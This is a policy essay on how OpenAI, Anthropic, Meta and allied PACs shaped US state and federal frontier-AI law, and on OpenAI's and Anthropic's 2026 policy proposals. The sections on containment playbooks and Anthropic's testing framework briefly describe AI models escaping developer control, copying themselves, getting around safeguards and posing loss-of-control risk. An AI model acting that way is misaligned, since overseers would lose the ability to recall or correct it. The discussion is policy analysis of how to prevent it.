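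Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the audits. It mostly made the leading developers' existing voluntary promises legally binding, so supporting it required little of them. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and Lehane instead asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had joined a federal testing agreement or the European Union's code of practice. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, and Google made no comparable endorsement.

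In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". A month later Meta set up a super PAC to back California politicians friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

### The subpoena to Encode

While the California legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small advocacy group that supported the bill. Calvin made this public in October 2025. He said that OpenAI had demanded his private communications about SB 53, and Goldman reports that he accused the company of using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

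Kwon replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. He said this raised a fair question about who was funding the group, and that subpoenas to outsiders who join a lawsuit are routine. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about money, but less well for a demand for messages about a state bill, since Musk was suing over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the demand does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate. Whatever the intention, a subpoena is far more burdensome to a group of Encode's size than to OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

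### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two days after Altman wrote of superintelligence that "the takeoff has started". The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta co-founded, called it unworkable. Google largely left the public argument to trade associations.

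Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing. The final version has no ban on release, cuts the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, and drops an audit requirement that the legislature had passed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the loss of that requirement to months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the weaker law.

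OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed. According to Fortune (2026), frontier developers would not be liable under the bill when their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or destroyed over $1 billion of property. New York's legislators had used nearly the same figures to define the harms developers must prevent. OpenAI had published its paper on preparing society for superintelligence that same month, so it was asking for a new social contract while supporting a bill that would have exempted it from liability for the worst outcomes.

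OpenAI reversed its position in May. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said the company had backed SB 3444 for its approach to safety standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval. This explanation is hard to accept in full, because the liability exemption was the bill's most conspicuous provision and OpenAI could have objected to it in April.

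OpenAI then joined Anthropic in supporting Illinois bill SB 315, which included the kind of audit that New York had removed. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic describes itself as the first AI lab to back the bill. Capitol News Illinois reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. According to the NYU centre, the technology lobby still opposed the bill fiercely, but without OpenAI or Anthropic.

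Auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so developers keep considerable control over the standard they must meet. The fines are also modest, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's main duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The threshold protects start-ups, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law to keep competitors out.

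### Attempts to block state laws

While these bills were pending, some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. The first attempt was the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, had supported the moratorium, while Anthropic had not.

OpenAI's support for a moratorium on state AI laws is hard to reconcile with its ten-year forecast from 2023. A moratorium starting in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, with no federal safety law to replace the state ones. A pause that long is easier to justify if AI is expected to develop slowly than if superintelligence is expected within the decade, because state rules would then be given up for the whole period in which they might matter.

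Republican leaders tried again in November, circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed. On 11 December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. His executive order could not cancel a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

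The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and addressing it mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After Mythos, officials began to take those worries seriously, apparently because a demonstrated capability persuaded them more than years of forecasts had.

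In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal rules for frontier models with a three-year block on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted so many state laws.

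The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the proposal. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the resulting FRONTIER Act preempts less state law than the earlier version and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, pay for outside audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the act would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

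OpenAI changed its position on preemption between March 2025 and June 2026. In March 2025 it wanted state laws preempted and offered only voluntary testing. In its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) endorsed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as models for federal law. It wanted Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models and to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. It still supported preempting state laws on the same risks, but "with a comprehensive federal framework in place".

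### Leading the Future and its opponents

The largest campaign group to come out of this dispute, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

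OpenAI says that the Brockmans' money is not company money. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor can see into its operations. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He also said that the corporate funders "all have a say".

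OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the group had received any money from the company, and Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. No published filing contradicts the denial. But Lehane's role means that OpenAI was involved in creating the group even if it never paid for it, and Brockman, whose fortune depends on OpenAI's value, has reason to spend his own money on policies that suit the company.

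Anthropic backed Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not be used on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's dollars out of campaign advertisements, but the donation can still support campaigns indirectly, because a nonprofit with its other costs covered can spend more of its remaining funds on them. Measured by corporate money alone, Anthropic was more directly involved than OpenAI.

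| Source of money | Recipient | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Leading the Future | Personal |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million together | Leading the Future | Personal |
| Dario Amodei, $1 million | Public First | Personal |
| Anthropic, millions of dollars | Nonprofit linked to Public First | Company |
| Meta, tens of millions of dollars | Its own super PACs, mainly for state races | Company |

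The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal election records, puts the combined total lower, at $21.3 million. Some of the advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and never mentioned AI law.

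Bores lost to Micah Lasher, finishing second. Leading the Future gained little from this, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as quoted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The result is also weak evidence that the attacks worked, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. A defeat can still frighten other legislators, whatever caused it. Sledge describes punishing opponents as part of the strategy that AI donors copied from the cryptocurrency industry.

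The campaign against Bores is in tension with OpenAI's policy papers. Calvin told Goldman in April that he hoped the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions to defeat Bores, its sponsor. Transformer notes that Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, although Andreessen Horowitz still opposed state regulation. The timing suggests that OpenAI's views influenced the group, but SB 315 had already passed by then, so the group gave up nothing by endorsing it.

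Employees seem to have influenced OpenAI's leaders more than outside critics did. Employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, and the company published its statement on political advocacy on 1 June. By the start of October, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026) attributes his decision to pressure from inside the company in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

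AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to the writer Molly White's tracker. Donors gave much more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million by late September, but that total includes money from both companies and individuals, given to both super PACs and nonprofits that need not name their donors. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

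The rest of its spending achieved little. Its affiliates spent the most in a competitive general election on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who received $4.8 million in support and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links the Democrats' capture of Congress partly to anger over data centres. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

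### One national standard or fifty

The companies' best argument against state laws does not depend on superintelligence. A developer releases the same model in every state, and complying with fifty sets of definitions and reporting deadlines would take up engineers' time without making anyone safer. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that no state can match. Because AI changes every few months and state legislatures often meet for only part of the year, it may need a specialist agency that can revise its tests quickly.

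All of this supports a good federal law, but not cancelling state laws before there is one, as the ten-year moratorium would have done. Speed is also a weaker argument for overriding state laws than it appears. California went from a veto to a signed law in twelve months, and Illinois added audits less than a year after that, while Congress passed no frontier safety law. If AI is changing as fast as the companies claim, that is a reason not to give a slow national legislature sole responsibility for regulating it.

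State laws on frontier AI safety have so far been similar, not the patchwork that was feared. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on those of California and New York, and all three apply their main duties at the same revenue threshold. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". The 781 state bills that OpenAI counted in 2025 concerned AI of every kind, and most would not have applied to the risks that a frontier safety law covers.

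Three similar state laws could still diverge as legislators amend them, and a fourth state might pass an incompatible one. A federal minimum standard would partly solve this problem while leaving states free to demand more. Companies generally want a federal maximum instead, because only a maximum guarantees them a single set of rules. Under a maximum, however, a mistake in the federal law would apply everywhere, and no state could correct it. The FRONTIER Act's lack of a whistleblower route is an example of such a mistake, since OpenAI's own agenda lists whistleblower protection among the features of the state laws that it wants Congress to build on.

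## OpenAI's industrial policy paper, April 2026

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with 20 proposals, eleven on the economy and nine on protecting society from AI's risks. It is much broader than the state bills, which covered what developers must do about their most powerful models. The paper deals with taxes, working hours, welfare and electricity as well as safety. OpenAI presents all the proposals as a response to the transition to superintelligence, but most would make sense even if AI never came close to superintelligence.

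### The argument for a new social contract

OpenAI states the paper's premise as fact: "we're beginning a transition toward superintelligence". Altman was less certain at the launch event that day. In the recording, OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), he says that progress is accelerating and that very powerful models are close, but also that "we may be wrong" and could "hit some wall". Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher who helped with the paper, recalled that during the months of drafting, many of his colleagues had gone from writing most of their own code to having AI write it. He thought this had made the researchers feel more urgency.

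The panel compared the moment with early 2020, when OpenAI's staff were checking COVID case numbers every day and planning to work from home while San Francisco's bars were still full. The comparison is fair in that exponential growth is easy to ignore until late. But the case numbers were public, whereas Altman relied partly on "the pipeline in front of us", meaning models that outsiders could not examine. Epidemics also slow as they run short of people to infect, and AI progress may have limits of its own.

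The second step in OpenAI's argument is that existing policy will not be enough. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the OpenAI newsletter that announced the paper, describes the measures under discussion in Washington as largely updates to existing policies. OpenAI accepts that markets should normally be left to work, but makes an exception for technologies whose risks and opportunities existing institutions cannot handle.

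In the passage that Gardels reproduces, OpenAI credits the American reforms of the early twentieth-century Progressive Era and the New Deal with adapting society to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production. These reforms included labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. OpenAI concludes that superintelligence "will require an even more ambitious form of industrial policy".

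The historical comparison is the weakest step in the paper's argument. The New Deal began in 1933, when roughly a quarter of American workers were unemployed, about fifty years after the first power stations opened. It is a precedent for reform after a disaster, whereas OpenAI wants governments to prepare before one. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) similarly judged that many of the ideas would become politically possible only if AI caused enough disruption to break up existing coalitions. It added that Congress can act quickly in an emergency, as it did with the bank rescue of 2008 and pandemic relief in 2020.

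Altman would presumably reply, as he said at the launch, that leaders make better decisions when they have had more time to debate them. This defence is sensible and does not require any proposal to pass soon. In Kingdon's terms, OpenAI was adding to the policy stream before a policy window opened. But even if the argument holds, it shows only that the response should be large. Someone could accept all of it and conclude that the state should own or stop the AI companies.

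### Which proposals need superintelligence

The main proposals differ in how far they depend on OpenAI's premise and in who would bear the cost.

| Proposal | Useful under ordinary automation? | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Yes, but payments would probably be small | Undecided: AI companies' shareholders or taxpayers |
| Higher taxes on capital | Yes | Investors and profitable companies |
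| Four-day-week pilots | Yes, probably more than under superintelligence | Employers, with some public incentive |
| Fast-response safety nets | Yes | Taxpayers |
| Access to AI as a basic need | Yes | Undecided, though any subsidy would help AI companies |
| Grid expansion | Yes, on a smaller scale | Private investors and the public |
| Audits of the strongest models | Yes, for hacking and biological weapons | Mostly developers |
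| Incident reporting | Yes | Developers, at low cost |
| Plans for uncontrollable systems | Only partly | Governments and developers |

Only the last proposal depends mainly on AI becoming far more capable, and even that one does not require superintelligence, since a system could get out of control without outperforming every human. Superintelligence would affect how much money the others involve and how soon they are needed. A government can therefore judge most of the proposals without first deciding whether OpenAI's forecast is right.

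### The public wealth fund

OpenAI's best-known proposal is a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. The fund would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI proposes this because most people may not receive the gains through ordinary wages. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of all shares. OpenAI also warns that gains could "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI".

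The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund would get its money. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* describes a fund "seeded by AI firms", which is more generous to OpenAI than the paper's text. According to Gardels, Altman has suggested elsewhere that every company above a certain valuation give the fund 2.5 per cent of its market value each year, paid in shares.

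In a hypothetical example of Altman's version, the rule covers companies worth $20 trillion in total, their value stays flat, and their shares pay dividends of 4 per cent a year. The fund would receive shares worth $500 billion in the first year. Those shares would pay $20 billion a year in dividends, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans.

Each year the companies issue another 2.5 per cent to the fund, which dilutes all shareholders, including the fund itself. After ten years the fund owns 1 − 0.975¹⁰ of the companies, or about 22 per cent. That stake is worth roughly $4.5 trillion and pays about $526 a person each year, which is too little to live on. If the companies had become ten times as valuable, the payment would be about $5,260. So the fund could exist without superintelligence, but it would be a substantial source of income only if AI made the companies' owners enormously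 richer.

Under Altman's version, the original shareholders would own 78 per cent of the companies after ten years instead of all of them. But the government could also start the fund by borrowing money to buy the same shares on the market. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and AI companies' shareholders would gain a very large buyer for their stock. OpenAI's paper allows either arrangement, so the proposal could impose a serious cost on shareholders or subsidise them.

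Futurism objected that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. Holding a wide range of assets would reduce this risk, though not by much if AI companies came to dominate the stock market. Citizens who receive AI dividends would also have a reason to oppose rules that reduce AI profits, and the government would be regulating companies whose success funded those dividends.

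### Taxing capital more and work less

American public pensions depend heavily on payroll taxes, which employers and employees pay on wages. If a company replaces staff with software, some of the money it paid in wages becomes profit, which is not subject to payroll tax. OpenAI suggests making up the lost revenue with higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly with taxes on automated labour. It would pair these with incentives for companies that keep and retrain their workers.

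Axios gives the top federal tax rates as 37 per cent on labour income, 20 per cent on capital gains and 21 per cent on corporate profits. Together, the taxes on profits and capital gains can raise almost as much as the tax on labour income. A million dollars of salary taxed at the top rate yields $370,000. A million dollars of profit yields $210,000 in corporate tax, plus $158,000 if shareholders realise the remaining $790,000 as a capital gain, for a total of $368,000. But shareholders can postpone the second payment for years by not selling, and neither corporate nor capital gains tax replaces the payroll tax that funds pensions.

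One reason to change the tax code does not depend on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) cites work by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who found that the code already taxes labour more heavily than capital. It therefore encourages companies to replace workers with machines even when the machines are barely more productive.

The cost to OpenAI depends on which tax Congress picks. A general rise in corporate tax would spread the burden over every profitable company, most of which do not sell AI. A tax on "sustained" returns would hit AI more directly, but the word "sustained" could exempt a young company for years. Brookings describes another idea under discussion, a tax on tokens, the small units of text that developers use to measure and charge for the use of their models. This tax would fall directly on OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI's phrase "taxes related to automated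 labor" could include a token tax, but it does not commit the company to one.

OpenAI's proposal of a capital gains tax is some evidence that its leaders took the economic problem seriously, because a company trying only to please the people in power would probably not have proposed one. As Axios pointed out, cutting taxes on capital has been the central economic aim of American conservatives since Ronald Reagan, and many of the paper's ideas resembled those of Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the AI industry's main opponents in Congress. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had tailored its requests to the Trump administration's stated priorities. The evidence is limited, because a company risks little by recommending a tax that Congress is very unlikely to pass.

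### Shorter weeks and faster welfare

OpenAI asks governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week "with no loss in pay", in a passage quoted by NDTV. Employers and unions would keep output and service at the same level during the trial. If the trial worked, they would make the shorter week permanent or let staff save the hours as paid leave. To maintain output after going from 40 hours to 32, workers would have to produce 25 per cent more per hour, which AI tools could plausibly make possible in some office jobs.

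However, an employer could use the same productivity gain to cut staff instead of hours. A firm with 100 employees could move everyone to a four-day week, or keep 80 of them on five days and save 20 salaries. An incentive would have to be worth more than those salaries, unless a union or a shortage of skilled staff made dismissals difficult. The same problem applies to the "benefits bonuses" OpenAI also suggests, through which companies would share savings from AI as better pensions or healthcare.

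The proposed four-day week is a plan for sharing the benefits of good tools, and it suits ordinary automation better than superintelligence. It assumes that employers will still need people for 32 hours a week. A superintelligence by OpenAI's definition would outperform even staff who use AI, so employers might not need those staff at all. Some jobs would survive because customers want a human being, and OpenAI separately proposes expanding work in care, education and community services.

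To deal with larger job losses, OpenAI proposes first making sure that existing welfare programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, can support many more people. It then proposes writing extra support into law in advance, to begin automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. This could include cash, training and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. According to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*, OpenAI wants AI's effects on work measured in real time, using unemployment rates and signs of job losses in particular regions or industries.

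The trigger may be the most practical idea in the economic half of the paper, because legislators could agree on it while still disagreeing about whether AI will cause mass unemployment. Those who think it won't would expect the programme to cost very little.

Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warned that temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement" could repeat the failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a now-defunct federal programme with restrictive eligibility rules. Proving that AI caused a particular layoff would be even harder than proving that imports did, since companies usually have several reasons for cutting staff. Using the general unemployment rate as the trigger for aid would avoid this problem, but the aid would then also be paid in recessions that had nothing to do with AI. Searchlight also argued that AI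 companies should pay into the system. Under OpenAI's outline, taxpayers would pay unless the new capital taxes covered the cost.

### Access to AI and the power to run it

OpenAI's commercial interest is clearest in its proposals on access and electricity. It wants governments to treat AI as essential infrastructure and make it affordable and widely available. The company made the same argument in August 2025 in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, which compared AI to electricity and clean water. A government that accepted the comparison might subsidise subscriptions for schools or poor households, and OpenAI, as one of the largest sellers, would receive part of the money. Officials could limit this advantage by buying from several suppliers or offering free models whose weights anyone can download.

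The right would not extend to the most advanced systems. OpenAI writes that taking part in the economy should depend on access to useful and affordable AI, and that safety may require tighter control of some models. Restricting access is reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of preventing a concentration of power. If superintelligence is as important as OpenAI says, the people who control it will have a great advantage over those who have only an affordable assistant.

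OpenAI wants government and business to form partnerships to expand the electricity grid quickly. In its October 2025 submission to the White House, it had asked for policies that would add 100 gigawatts of new energy a year across the country. Its own data centre project, Stargate, had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity at the time and a target of ten, a tenth of what OpenAI wanted the country to add each year. Other industries and households would use some of that power, but few organisations had more to gain from it than OpenAI.

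A stronger grid would be useful even without superintelligence, so the dispute is over who pays for it. An earlier AI plan from Senator Mark Kelly's office said that families and small businesses must not bear the cost of supplying data centres, and that AI companies should strengthen the infrastructure they depend on. OpenAI agrees that data centres should cover their own energy costs. A public-private partnership can still shift risk to the public, for instance if a utility builds power lines for data centres that never open.

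### Audits, near misses and systems that cannot be recalled

The safety proposals rest on a change in Altman's thinking. At the launch he said that early AI safety researchers had expected only a handful of powerful AIs and thought it would be enough to make those behave well. He now expects many, including freely downloadable models that are good at finding security flaws. Even if every leading company prevented misuse of its own models, someone could misuse another one, so society needs better computer security, disease detection and rapid medical treatments. Altman said that OpenAI must still make its own systems safe. Power companies, hospitals and governments, however, would have to pay for much of the defence.

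OpenAI's cautious auditing proposal recommends developing standards and a network of auditors, then preparing for a time when a small number of models that threaten national security need audits before and after release. Like the strict rules in OpenAI's earlier proposals, the audits are set for the future.

An audit also needs to have consequences for the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a more detailed plan that OpenAI published in early June and found that the evaluator could not block a model's release. Such an audit would usefully inform the government and the public, but a company could release a model despite a bad report.

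Incident reporting does not depend on a forecast. Ecoffet explained that OpenAI had borrowed the idea partly from aviation, where airlines report near misses as well as accidents so that others can learn from them. If one company's model found a way around its safeguards, competitors could check their own models for the same weakness. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they provide more to learn from, and they do less harm. Embarrassment would discourage companies from reporting, and a voluntary scheme would probably miss the incidents they most wanted to hide.

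The "model containment playbooks" are response plans for dangerous or uncontrolled AI. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded or that has copied itself to machines the developer does not control. A useful plan would have to settle in advance who may order a shutdown, which cloud providers must cooperate and how countries would warn one another. OpenAI's summary calls for coordination but does not assign these powers. The playbooks are the part of the paper that comes closest to the dangers that make superintelligence different from earlier technologies, but they cover only the response after something has gone wrong.

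### Reactions

Most informed critics thought OpenAI was right to raise the subject but disagreed about why it had done so. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank and a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that governments were wrongly treating AI as a technology problem when it was a structural change in the economy. She considered the paper useful for setting an agenda, but she called OpenAI "the most interested party" and said the conversation should not end with the company that had started it.

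Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI in the US Senate, agreed with OpenAI that safety nets were falling behind, but she complained that the Senate had already heard most of the paper's ideas in nine AI policy forums during 2023 and 2024. She thought the mechanisms for carrying them out were missing. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund supports her point, since the proposal has a purpose and a list of possible investments but no source of money.

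Although OpenAI had subpoenaed his group, Encode, Nathan Calvin found the paper more concrete than OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing, incident reporting and limits on government use of AI. But he thought these suggestions conflicted with Leading the Future's lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* similarly contrasted the paper with Altman's earlier threat that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act.

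The harshest criticism came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote that the proposals would change society fundamentally and would not happen without a lot of political work, which OpenAI was not doing. He concluded that the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". A company that says only a new social contract will do can dismiss each modest bill as inadequate while knowing that the new social contract will not pass. Leicht said a better plan would put the industry's money and lobbying skill behind the proposals.

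Within three months, OpenAI was supporting compulsory audits and federal evaluations, which partly rebuts the charge of regulatory nihilism. Pressure from employees and critics may explain this support better than the paper does. Leicht's criticism applies better to the economic proposals, which would cost the industry more.

*Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (Nicastro, 2026) praised the paper's proposed deregulation from a libertarian point of view but rejected its proposals for redistribution as old ideas that had failed. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) described the paper as marketing by a company facing stronger competition and an approaching stock market listing. Goldman noted that the paper came out on the same day as a long New Yorker investigation that questioned Altman's trustworthiness. OpenAI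 may have chosen the date with the article in mind, but Ecoffet's account of months of drafting suggests that the article did not prompt the paper.

### After publication

OpenAI invited comments by email and offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for its models. It also announced that a workshop for discussions would open in Washington in May. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun to review possible grant recipients. The grants are small by the standards of AI politics. The Brockmans' personal gift to Leading the Future would have paid for 250 of them at the maximum size. The credits have a higher face value, but they cost OpenAI less than that because it supplies the service itself.

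Several of the paper's proposals have appeared in bills, but most of those bills predate it. Sanders had introduced legislation for a 32-hour week (Axios, *The four-day workweek gets a new booster*, 2025) before OpenAI suggested trials. California and New York already required incident reporting. Illinois's audit law and the federal FRONTIER Act came after the paper, but legislators had been debating audits well before then, so neither is good evidence that OpenAI changed their minds.

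The economic proposals were initially further from being taken up by Congress. Axios wrote in April that they might not be on the legislative radar "today or tomorrow". Brookings found that some elected officials and candidates were already promoting related ideas, including public wealth funds and more generous unemployment insurance. It also described Anthropic, which published its own plan for responding to job losses, as the first leading AI developer to release an economic policy framework, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's 20 ideas as one.

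## Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing, June to October 2026

On 10 June 2026, two months after OpenAI's paper, Amodei published an essay calling on governments to require tests of the most powerful AI models and to block the dangerous ones. Anthropic released two policy frameworks with it, one on testing and one on job losses. By October the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the testing framework. Several of Anthropic's usual allies thought the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop.

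### From forecast to law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern in which AI becomes more capable as developers train it with more computing power. He writes that powerful AI is likely if the pattern holds for another year or two. Congress can take several years to pass a law, so legislators who wait for powerful AI before starting will finish too late. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

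This argument would also have supported strict laws in 2023, and Amodei explains why he did not ask for them then. Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it could not tell what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written too early might have forced companies to take the wrong precautions. Amodei says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules, which omitted some of the largest risks while requirements of little value could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than Congress can amend a law. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, which would produce evidence for stricter laws later.

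Amodei had already given this explanation in 2025. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he says that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date. Anthropic had also objected to that bill because it would have enforced safety standards before any harm had occurred, which is almost exactly what Amodei wanted the federal government to do in June 2026.

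He says the evidence had changed. Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic announced in April, convinced him that frontier models already threatened banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after. He therefore concluded that disclosure was no longer enough.

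The argument depends less on the forecast than the essay's title suggests. Amodei had believed in rapid progress for years without asking for compulsory tests, and he asked for them only after seeing what one model could do. Testing models that can attack banks would make sense even if nobody ever trained a better one. The forecast mainly explains the urgency, but it also explains why Anthropic wants tests for loss of control and automated AI research, where less of the danger was visible in June.

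Amodei also declined to request every measure his forecast might justify. He wrote that AI might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments might then need harsher measures. He wanted to wait until the danger was clearer before designing them, as he had in 2024. If AI progresses as fast as he expects, waiting could again cause governments to act too late.

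### How the testing would work

The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. They would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development.

These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

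1. The company tests its own models and publishes the results. It also publishes an overall risk report at least every six months.
2. An outside evaluator gets access to the company's most capable models and to the uncensored reports, then publishes a review. This requirement takes effect within six months of the law's passage.
3. A government agency checks the reports and reviews. It can act if one is missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator did not get enough time or access. It can also act if either the company or the evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm that existing safeguards do not remove.
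4. The agency seeks fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem. In extreme cases it can seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic left open whether the agency could impose these penalties itself or would have to sue for them. It also left open whether the agency could act on its own assessment of a model's risk. If it could not, the evaluator's opinion would be very important. To keep companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was judging.

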